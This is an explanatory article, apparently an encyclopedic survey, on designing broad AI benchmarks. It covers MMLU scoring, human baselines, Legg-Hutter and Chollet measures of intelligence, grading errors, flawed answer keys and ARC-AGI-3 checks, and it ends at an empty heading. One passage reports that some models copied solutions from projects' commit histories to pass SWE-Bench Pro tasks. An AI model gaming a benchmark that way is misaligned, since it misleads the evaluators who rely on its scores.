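# Broad multi-task benchmarks for general intelligence: task design, human baselines and memorisation

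## What a broad benchmark is and what it is meant to measure

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed test made up of a set of problems, a procedure for presenting them and a rule for marking the results. Research groups use it to compare their systems on the same terms. Most benchmarks cover one skill, such as recognising objects in photographs. A broad benchmark tests one system on machine-graded tasks from many domains and reports the results together, and its designers usually hope that the total indicates general ability. How well it does so depends on how they design the test and on what they take general ability to be.

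### From one question to a score

Suppose that four daps are worth seven yaps, and that five yaps are worth three baps. Are 42 baps worth (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 or (D) 30 daps? The units are made up, so the question has to be answered by arithmetic. Forty-two baps are worth 70 yaps, and 70 yaps are worth 40 daps, so the answer is C.

This is an item, the smallest unit of a benchmark. An item is one question, puzzle or game with its own score. This one comes from MMLU, a test of 57 school, university and professional subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. To present the item to a language model, a program writes a prompt that begins with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about high school mathematics, then gives the question and its four options, and ends with "Answer:". The zero-shot prompt contains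 nothing else, while the few-shot prompt also includes up to five solved questions from the same subject before this one. The model assigns each of the letters A to D a probability of coming next, and the program takes the most likely letter as the model's answer and awards the point if it is C.

This task is autogradeable because no person judges any part of it. The software around the model is called the harness, and it sets the prompt and, on newer tests, the tools, memory and limits. Its settings can change a model's score. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, got 43.9% of MMLU right with solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% without them.

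The overall score is the percentage of the 14,079 test questions that the model answers correctly, so the daps item counts for about 0.007 percentage points. A score of 43.9% is hard to interpret without reference points. The lower one is the chance level, which is 25% because each question has four options. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than that. The upper one has to come from people. A human control group takes the same items under stated conditions, and the designers use a statistic from its results, such as the mean, the median or the best member's score, as the human baseline.

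Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human baselines. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. For experts they estimated 89.8%, using strong candidates' results in the real exams where they had them and an educated guess where they didn't. A human-normalised score rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and the human baseline is 1. The same GPT-3 answers score 0.29 against the expert baseline and about 2 against the crowd workers.

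The total score also hides large differences between subjects. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, which is close to what guessing would get.

### Why chess was not enough

In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell described chess as a game that draws on reasoning, search, planning and several kinds of learning. People assumed at the time that a program would need those general abilities to play it well, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses this history to explain why skill at chess implies general ability in a person but not necessarily in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that also serve for other things. A program can play well through search and hand-coded knowledge,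 and its skill then reflects the intelligence of its programmers. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) argues that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

The difficulty remains when a program is trained on data. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2, and Five beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

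Using many tasks makes such shortcuts less useful, since a trick for one game helps little across fifty. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built *The Arcade Learning Environment* on this idea, using games for the Atari 2600 console. They wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent real situations, and made by independent parties, so that the experimenters' own preferences could not shape the test. They tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others. The unseen games exposed a weakness in one method, DISCO, which picks out objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the tuning games but far worse on the others.

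GLUE, by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), collected existing language tasks to favour models that share knowledge across tasks. Top models passed the human level on GLUE within a year, and on the harder SuperGLUE in about the same time. Both benchmarks were then saturated, meaning that their scores could no longer distinguish the best systems. MMLU came in 2020, and in 2022 BIG-bench pooled more than 200 tasks from several hundred contributors.

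The ARC series, which Chollet began in 2019, uses visual puzzles that each follow their own rule. Scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A harder second version followed in 2025. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with interactive environments, the first major change of format in the series according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described the new version at its launch as the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence.

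Designers have shared the aim of breadth since 2012, but they have agreed much less on what the total score should represent. The literature contains at least three answers.

### Performance summed over many environments

Legg and Hutter boil a long list of expert definitions down to one phrase: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn the phrase into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Almost any game, exam or job fits this scheme. The agent's universal intelligence is

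$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, which may be a program, a person at a keyboard or anything else that turns a history of observations, rewards and actions into a next action;
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
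- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit, so that a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024;
- $\Upsilon$, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score.

One of their small environments rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the best strategy is to alternate. An agent that keeps statistics only on the current observation and action cannot learn this, but one that also remembers its recent moves can, which slightly raises its $\Upsilon$. Deep Blue earns nearly all the available reward in the chess environment and almost none elsewhere, so it has a lower $\Upsilon$ than a crude learner that picks up simple regularities wherever they occur.

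Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, so some must count for more. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and weighting by simplicity rewards an agent, on average, for reasoning in the same way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

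Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, because the sum has infinitely many terms and $K$ cannot be computed even for one of them. Proving that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does, but some of those run for ever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore estimated the score by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, discarded those that ran too long, let each agent interact with the rest and averaged the rewards. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so a simple average already gives them more weight. In long trials, the agents ranked in the expected order, from one that acts at random, which scored zero, to the most sophisticated learner.

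The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment that gives normal rewards while the agent follows one fixed policy, and no reward after the agent first departs from it. If the reference machine gives this environment a heavy weight, the policy scores well, however poor it is. They prove that any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score on some machine, and that AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest score on one machine, can come arbitrarily close to the minimum on another.

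Legg and Veness had hoped that a simple, natural machine would give sensible results. Their results held up under small modifications, but they tried only one basic design. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. In practice, a benchmark that sums scores over tasks always depends on weights that someone chose, and no mathematical method has yet supplied neutral ones.

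### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet objects to adding up skill at all. Developers can buy skill at any task they know about, either by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data, and neither purchase makes the system better at anything new. He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, relative to what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. In slightly simplified notation:

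$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in a chosen scope. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value someone places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. $P$ is the system's priors, the relevant information it starts with, and $E$ is its experience, the relevant new information it receives in training. $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, which is how far a solution that works in the test must differ from the simplest one that would have worked in training.

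He illustrates that last quantity with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Being ready for such surprises takes a longer program, and the formula gives credit only where they occur.

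How large a surprise a system can handle gives Chollet his scale of generalisation:

- None: a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position.
- Local generalisation, or robustness: new cases of a familiar kind, as when a classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs labels a new picture.
- Broad generalisation, or flexibility: a wide family of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee. A household robot that can make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would qualify.
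- Extreme generalisation: entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he found this only in living things.

A second distinction, between system-centric and developer-aware generalisation, matters more for benchmark design. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not met before. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. An engineer who has studied a type of IQ puzzle can write the solution into a program, which will then solve puzzles that are new to it without having worked out the method itself. Chollet criticises the Atari suite and GLUE on these grounds. Developers knew the tasks and could prepare for each one, so even a longer list of tasks only tested skill at known tasks. The Atari researchers partly addressed this by separating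 the games used for tuning from those used for testing, but every game is public, so the split works only if other teams keep to it.

ARC was his attempt at a stricter test. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and must produce the "after" grid exactly. The puzzles assume only knowledge of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, which people have from infancy or nearly so. The designers kept 200 of the 600 evaluation puzzles private, from developers as well as the public. The ARC score was the percentage of puzzles solved, which approximates the formula only if solvers bring similar knowledge and practice. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the formula because it compares how many actions a system needs with how many people need.

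The denominator is still the weakest part of the measure because, as Chollet concedes, prior knowledge would be impractical to measure fully. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, but the prior knowledge of a language model trained on much of the internet is hardly similar to a person's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* nevertheless keeps the standard, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that learns as efficiently as humans.

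Legg and Hutter had already argued against including resource limits in the definition. In their example, a rat with human problem-solving abilities would not be cleverer than a human merely because its brain is smaller. That example concerns computing power. The two sides disagree less about data than they appear to, since an agent that learns slowly misses out on reward while it learns, which lowers its $\Upsilon$.

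### Coverage of human cognition

The remaining answer starts from human cognition. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) split general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition. They propose testing each faculty with several tasks and reporting where the system falls in the distribution of adult scores, which gives a profile of ten positions. They argue that earlier benchmarks, including Chollet's, leave out much of human cognition and compare systems with people too loosely. Shane Legg, co-author of the universal formula, also co-wrote the paper.

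In a profile, unlike a sum, strength in one faculty does not make up for weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious gap in even one faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people manage. This hypothesis will take some time to test, because they find few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) or social cognition.

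Using human abilities as the standard has its own drawbacks. It leaves out abilities that people lack, and Burnell and colleagues grant that some human faculties may not matter in a machine. Chollet also accepts the human standard because, he argues, human tasks are the only range anyone can meaningfully assess at present. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) was an attempt to do without a human standard.

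### One pair of systems, three verdicts

An invented example with two systems, Archive and Novice, illustrates the disagreement. Archive has had a huge amount of training on almost everything people commonly do but learns slowly, while Novice has had little training but learns fast. A tester puts both into four environments, weighted by the simplicity rule, and records the share of the available reward each collects.

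| Environment | Weight | Archive | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Trading game | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Puzzle new to both | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Archive has the higher summed performance, 0.79 to 0.60, because Novice loses reward on every task while it learns. But this lead depends on the choice of reference machine. A different machine might give the new puzzle the shortest description and so the weight of 1/2, leaving the guessing game with 1/8. Archive's score would then fall to 0.49, while Novice's would stay at 0.60.

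Ranking the systems by efficiency reverses the original order without changing the weights. Both systems eventually master the maze, and the amounts here are fractions of the information in a solution. Archive started with 0.9 and needed another 0.1 from practice. Its remaining generalisation difficulty was 0.05, so its efficiency is 0.05/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.05. Novice started with 0.2, gained 0.4 from practice and faced a difficulty of 0.5, so its efficiency is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.83.

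Suppose that Archive beats the median adult in nine faculties but fails at learning, while Novice beats the median adult in seven but falls short in memory, social cognition and problem solving because it lacks the knowledge. On coverage, neither system matches the range of human cognition. A buyer who needs a legal assistant tomorrow would still pick Archive, and a laboratory with an unfamiliar problem might well prefer Novice.

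### The steps of the design

Whichever account a designer prefers, the same work follows:

1. Choose tasks that cover the intended domains and that a program can grade.
2. Test a human control group on the same items and state which human baseline the scores refer to.
3. Look for contamination (test items or close copies in the training data) and guard against memorisation, which is answering from stored solutions.
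4. Produce fresh items, for instance by recombination, which permutes or combines the parts of known ones.
5. Fix the test conditions, from the number of worked examples to the tools and memory in the harness.
6. Decide how to combine scores from domains with different scales and chance levels.
7. Leave room for floor and ceiling effects, in which scores bunch at the bottom or top of the scale and hide real differences.
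8. Check what the total measures, including whether a general factor, a single statistical dimension, accounts for much of the variation across tasks.

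## Choosing the tasks and grading them by machine

Benchmark designers cannot sample cognitive tasks at random because no complete list of them exists. They draw tasks from available sources, such as volunteers' ideas, existing exams or a psychological theory, and the benchmark has the same gaps as its source. The source also largely determines how answers are graded. Exam questions come with an answer key and bug reports come with the software project's own tests, but either can turn out to be unsuitable for grading a machine's answers.

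### Where the tasks come from

BIG-bench took its tasks from an open call. Researchers submitted them to a public repository, where other contributors reviewed them. This brings in ideas that no single team would have, but it over-represents tasks that volunteers enjoy devising and can put into text. Few people submit tasks based on the routine work that fills most jobs. The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (2025) came from a call to specialists and were limited to ones that leading models could not yet answer, so the set leans towards expert academic knowledge.

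MMLU starts from school and professional subjects. Students collected its questions from free online sources, which Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, traced to textbooks, exam papers and quizzes. Exams exist for what schools teach and professions certify, so this method over-samples book knowledge. It misses abilities that nobody examines because nearly every adult has them, such as recognising a friend's voice or finding the way out of a building. It also carries over the outlook of its sources, so MMLU's law and accounting questions rely on American rules without naming the country.

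A benchmark that spans many subjects can still cover one of them thinly. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, sorted the questions of several benchmarks by textbook topic and measured how evenly the questions were spread across topics. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 1 when every topic has the same number of questions and 0 when one topic has them all. A hundred questions split 70, 10, 10 and 10 over four topics would score 0.68. The 21 machine-learning questions they took from Humanity's Last Exam had the same score, and 85 from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, scored 0.81. A set of 970 questions they generated chapter by chapter from three textbooks scored 0.98. Size explains part of the gap, since 21 questions cannot cover more than 21 topics.

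Psychologists have a list that covers human ability more widely. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after three of them, rests on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests by how closely people's scores on them rise and fall together. It places broad abilities under general intelligence, and narrow abilities such as induction under the broad ones. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned it into a plan for testing AI systems, and an overall score, with ten broad abilities:

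- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The plan deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge. Less obviously, it can also miss abilities that nearly all adults share to the same degree, even though a machine may lack them. The model behind the plan comes from factor analysis, which finds abilities in which people differ, so these shared abilities barely show up in the scores.

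Burnell and colleagues drew their ten faculties from psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Unlike Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, they list attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. They count factual knowledge as part of memory, give mathematics no faculty of its own, and treat speed as something to measure on every task.

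Burnell and colleagues also set five demands on the tasks, which a broad sample of adults would take as well:

- Targeted: a task isolates one ability, so that a low score points to a particular weakness.
- Held out: the test items stay private, because a system that has seen the solutions may not need the ability.
- Independently verified: a third party audits both the tasks and the results.
- Varied in difficulty for people: the set includes tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, along with tasks at the limit of human ability.
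- Varied in structure and format: each faculty gets several kinds of task, since the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores by themselves.

Some of these demands conflict. An outside auditor needs access to the private items, which creates another way for the items to leak. A task that isolates one ability seldom resembles real work, which usually requires several at once.

ARC's designers tried to remove all learned knowledge from the tasks. The environments of *ARC-AGI-3* are short turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Like the first ARC puzzles, they assume only core knowledge, such as objects, goals and simple geometry, but this now includes everyday physics such as falling and bouncing. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Players get no instructions and have to work out the aim of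 the game. Schooling therefore gives a player little advantage, but the games leave out language, factual knowledge and nearly all social understanding. They over-sample visual puzzles with exact rules, and a system that masters them might still be unable to follow a conversation.

### Checking that the tasks differ

Many tasks protect against shortcuts only if they really differ. The ARC-AGI-3 team therefore compared environments by the length of the programs that solve them. Two environments are probably too alike if one program can solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end:

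$$L_{AB} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_A + L_B)$$

Here $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the separate solutions, and $L_{AB}$ is the length of the joint one. Suppose each environment has a 300-line solution. A joint program of 280 lines would show that the environments are near-copies. A joint program of 500 lines would show that they share some structure, and the pair would pass.

The rule is lenient because a program that solves both environments also solves each one alone, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest solution to either. If the shortest solutions have 400 and 100 lines, the joint program must have at least 400, well above the threshold of 250, so the pair passes even if the small environment is a fragment of the large one. Programs that people write are rarely the shortest possible, so in practice the rule catches somewhat more pairs, but still mainly near-copies.

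For written questions, Islam and colleagues used a filter that needed fewer resources. They turned each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and deleted one of any pair whose lists were too similar. They also checked whether the ranking of the twelve models changed with the topic. On some machine-learning topics it differed from the ranking by average accuracy, which suggests that those topics add information. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because each topic has few questions.

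### What grading errors do to a score

A grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the joint effect for human graders, and the same arithmetic holds for a program:

$$r = s\,\theta + \alpha\,(1 - \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the share of answers that are really right, $s$ is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, $\alpha$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and $r$ is the score that appears in the results.

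If a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a system with a true accuracy of 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 73%, and a system with a true accuracy of 20% scores 22%. The grader overstates the weak system's accuracy, understates the strong one's and shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 51. If the grader's error rates are known and are the same for every system, the true accuracy can be recovered as $(r - \alpha)/(s - \alpha)$, where $r$ is the measured score, $s$ is the share of right answers accepted and $\alpha$ is the share of wrong answers accepted.

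### Multiple choice and guessing

Multiple choice nearly eliminates one of these errors. The program only compares letters, so it almost never rejects an answer that matches the key. Islam and colleagues chose the format because it needs no judge, but it also gives credit for lucky guesses. With four options, $s$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is the chance level, 0.25. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, so it could answer an estimated (0.439 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 25%, of the questions without luck.

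Exam designers usually write this correction as $R - W/(k-1)$, where $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $k$ the number of options. Suppose a student takes a test of 100 four-option questions, knows 60 of the answers and guesses the other 40. On average 10 of the guesses will be right, for a total of 70 right and 30 wrong. The corrected score is then $70 - 30/3 = 60$, the number of answers the student knew.

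The correction assumes that anyone who does not know the answer guesses at random among all the options. A student who can rule out two options on each of those 40 questions will get about 20 of them right, and the corrected score rises to 73. A student who chooses a tempting wrong option every time gets a corrected score of 47. The correction does not change the ranking when every system answers every question, so it matters mainly when systems may skip questions or when tests have different numbers of options.

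Some questions can be answered from the options alone. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that never sees the question might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might also infer that the question is about recycling and answer that question, which takes some real knowledge. To tell these cases apart, they had models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong.

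Adding answer options to a multiple-choice question lowers the expected score from guessing, but each added option may be flawed. MMLU-Pro added options that a language model had written to be wrong, and Balepur and colleagues found that some were implausible and others were correct.

### Exact answers and unit tests

When a system has to write its own answer, guessing hardly helps, and the larger problem is that the grader can reject right answers. One item in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls while a fourth rests on top. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, where $P$ is the weight of a ball. The answer key has $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal, but the grading program compared the form of the two expressions and gave no credit.

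Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review such failures for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. In the runs they audited, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 56 PHYBench questions on every attempt, and the grader was at fault in 40 of them. On PRISM-Physics, which also grades by fixed rules, the grader was at fault in 48 of 74 such failures. The physicists blamed the model for only three of these 130 failures, and faulty questions or answer keys for the remaining 39. However, a review of failures alone cannot find wrong answers that the grader accepted.

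Programming benchmarks avoid comparing texts by running the code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The system receives a bug report and the code, and its fix must pass tests that failed before, without breaking tests that already passed. The system does not see the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% turned out to have serious flaws:

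- In 35.5% the tests were too narrow. One problem asks for a program to read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentions. A correct fix with another function name fails.
- In 18.8% the tests were too wide. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that repaired three.
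- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic screen of 731 tasks that flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and engineers working separately judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

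The leading models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes came from tests too weak to reject incomplete fixes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

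The faults in both benchmarks came from how their tasks were chosen. The projects' contributors wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and had no reason to allow for every other correct solution.

### Simulators

In ARC-AGI-3 the game itself registers a win, so grading doesn't depend on an answer key that could contain errors. But a bug can create a shortcut, and a level can be so easy that random moves win it. To remove trivial levels, the designers ran a random player for up to 50,000 moves. They also required that it beat no level after the introductory one in a run of a million moves. Finally, they replayed recorded wins and losses to confirm that the game gave the same result each time.

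For a more exact figure, they mapped levels as graphs, with a node for each game state and an edge for each possible move. From these graphs they could calculate, or at least bound, the probability that random play wins. They accepted a level only if random play would win at most once in 10,000 tries. Introductory levels evidently have a looser limit, since random play wins the first level of one public environment once in 355 tries.

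The limit of one in 10,000 on a random player's chance of winning is far stricter than the one-in-four chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer, but it applies to a single try. A random player with 1,000 fresh tries at a level exactly at the limit would have a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, chance of winning at least once. A system may also find a bug that lets it finish a 20-move level in two moves. The designers reduce the effect on the score by capping each level's credited efficiency at 1.15 times the human baseline.

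### Language models as graders

A language model can recognise that two differently written answers mean the same thing. Humanity's Last Exam uses one as its grader, and in the physics audit, grading errors caused only four of the 98 failures on that exam.

Models grade less dependably when they have no reference answer and must apply a general rule. Balepur and colleagues had models judge whether exam questions broke any of 19 rules of good question writing. On questions written for students, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 87% of the time, but always answering "no fault" would have agreed 93% of the time because faults were rare. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30. GPT-5 did better at spotting shortcuts in the options, with a kappa of 0.61. A designer who relies on a model grader therefore needs to check it against a sample of human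 verdicts for the same kind of task, using more than raw agreement.

### Wrong answer keys

None of these graders helps if the answer key is wrong. The largest recent audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam. *BenchBench* (2026) checks software-generated questions in several domains, and *VeRA* (2026) checks the new variants it generates from competition mathematics problems.

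| Questions | Audit | Number checked | How chosen | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gema and colleagues | 5,700 | 100 at random per subject | Over 9% of the sample, an estimated 6.49% of the whole test |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues | 2,500 | All | 1,143 repaired, 689 unresolved |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | Ansari and colleagues | 98 | Those GPT-5.6 Sol always failed | 86 |
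| CMT-Benchmark (physics) | Ansari and colleagues | 50 | All | 30 |
| Generated machine-learning questions | Islam and colleagues | 100 | At random | 3 |
| Generated finance questions, two sets | Islam and colleagues | 80 and 22 | At random | 0 and 0 |
| Generated questions, several domains | *BenchBench* | 146 | Sample across types | 5 |
| Generated mathematics variants | *VeRA* | 220 | Fresh variants | 0 |

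The figures differ partly because the auditors counted different things. Gema and colleagues included unclear questions, questions with several right answers and questions with none. Their estimate for all of MMLU is lower than the share in their sample because taking 100 questions from every subject gives small subjects too much weight. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions. Many of these faults were simple errors in copying the key from a textbook. In formal logic, one key accepts $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ but rejects $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$, although the two are equivalent.

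Such faults can change how models rank. On the virology questions, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place to first when Gema and colleagues removed the faulty items. The jump in rank exaggerates the change, because the model had trailed the leader by only three points and the second ranking included only ten models, four of which tied for first.

The 1,143 repairs to Humanity's Last Exam overstate the number of wrong answer keys, because they include questions where only the worked solution needed correcting, which does not affect the score. Wrong keys were still common. One question concerns a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The task is to work out how often the second model accepts a word when both models are identical. The answer in the key was less than 100% of the time, because of rounding differences in the hardware,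 but in theory it is exactly 100%. The repairs raised models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, had experts make the final decisions but also used leading models' answers as evidence, which may have tilted some repairs towards the answers models tend to give.

A benchmark that admits only questions that models fail will accumulate questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that contributors send in 10,000 questions, that 5% have a wrong key, and that models solve 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 950 sound questions and all 500 with a wrong key, provided that no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. About a third of the finished test is then faulty. This may help to explain why audits find so many more faults in Humanity's Last Exam than in MMLU. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the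 exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

Corrected scores also need careful interpretation. On the physics part of the exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that the physicists kept. If the model had scored zero on the 86 discarded questions, dropping them alone would have raised its score to about 82%. The improvement therefore depends on the physicists' judgement that those questions were faulty. CMT-Benchmark offers stronger evidence, because experts repaired 29 questions and discarded only one, and the model's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

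An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate were $p$, a random sample of $n$ questions would contain no errors with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the error rate of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. VeRA reports a bound of 1.4%, or 2.0% if variants of the same problem share their errors. For the 22 personal finance questions that Islam and colleagues checked, the bound is nearly 13%. Their three errors in 100 are compatible with a rate as high as 7.6%, so the sample is too small to show that generated questions have better answer keys than MMLU.

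Expert checking is slow, at about 24 minutes per question for Islam and colleagues, so auditors look for ways to narrow down which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right and found two wrong answer keys among 25 questions in a high-school statistics exam. But the automatic warning signs tested in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) caught only two to four of the nine known faults in 373 MMLU questions. Flagging also misses any wrong key that models agree with. Islam and colleagues sensibly checked a random sample as well as the questions that strong models missed.

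### Work that a program cannot mark

Requiring machine grading excludes much of what people use their intelligence for, such as writing a persuasive letter, settling a quarrel or deciding which scientific problem deserves a year's work. Models might therefore score almost perfectly on a benchmark and still be poor at open-ended work. Ansari and colleagues provide some evidence for this. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.5% on the repaired questions of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, but similar agents did not fully solve any of the open physics problems they were given. Open problems are also harder than exam questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

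Defenders of machine grading can reply that an open-ended task can still have a checkable result. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof that nobody has written before, and Ansari and colleagues cite an AI system's Lean proof that resolved one of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Well-built unit tests and simulators also accept solutions that their designers never imagined. This reply works for mathematics, code and games, but it hardly applies to a task like writing the persuasive letter.

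Burnell and colleagues note that creative work has to be both new and good, and that people disagree about what is good. They propose instead testing abilities that creativity draws on, such as producing many different ideas or switching between ways of thinking, which a program can still do. Whether good scores on these tests predict good creative work is an empirical question, and they acknowledge that the evidence linking the faculties they describe to real-world performance has yet to be gathered.

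The remaining option is to pay people to grade. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues let human testers assess their tasks, using whatever tests are best at the time. OpenAI does something similar with GDPval. Professionals write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI calls this method expensive but increasingly necessary. Human grading also makes results harder to repeat, because another panel may apply a different standard. Burnell and colleagues would keep the machine-graded tests for diagnosing weaknesses and add trials on real work before anyone uses a system.

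## Testing a human control group

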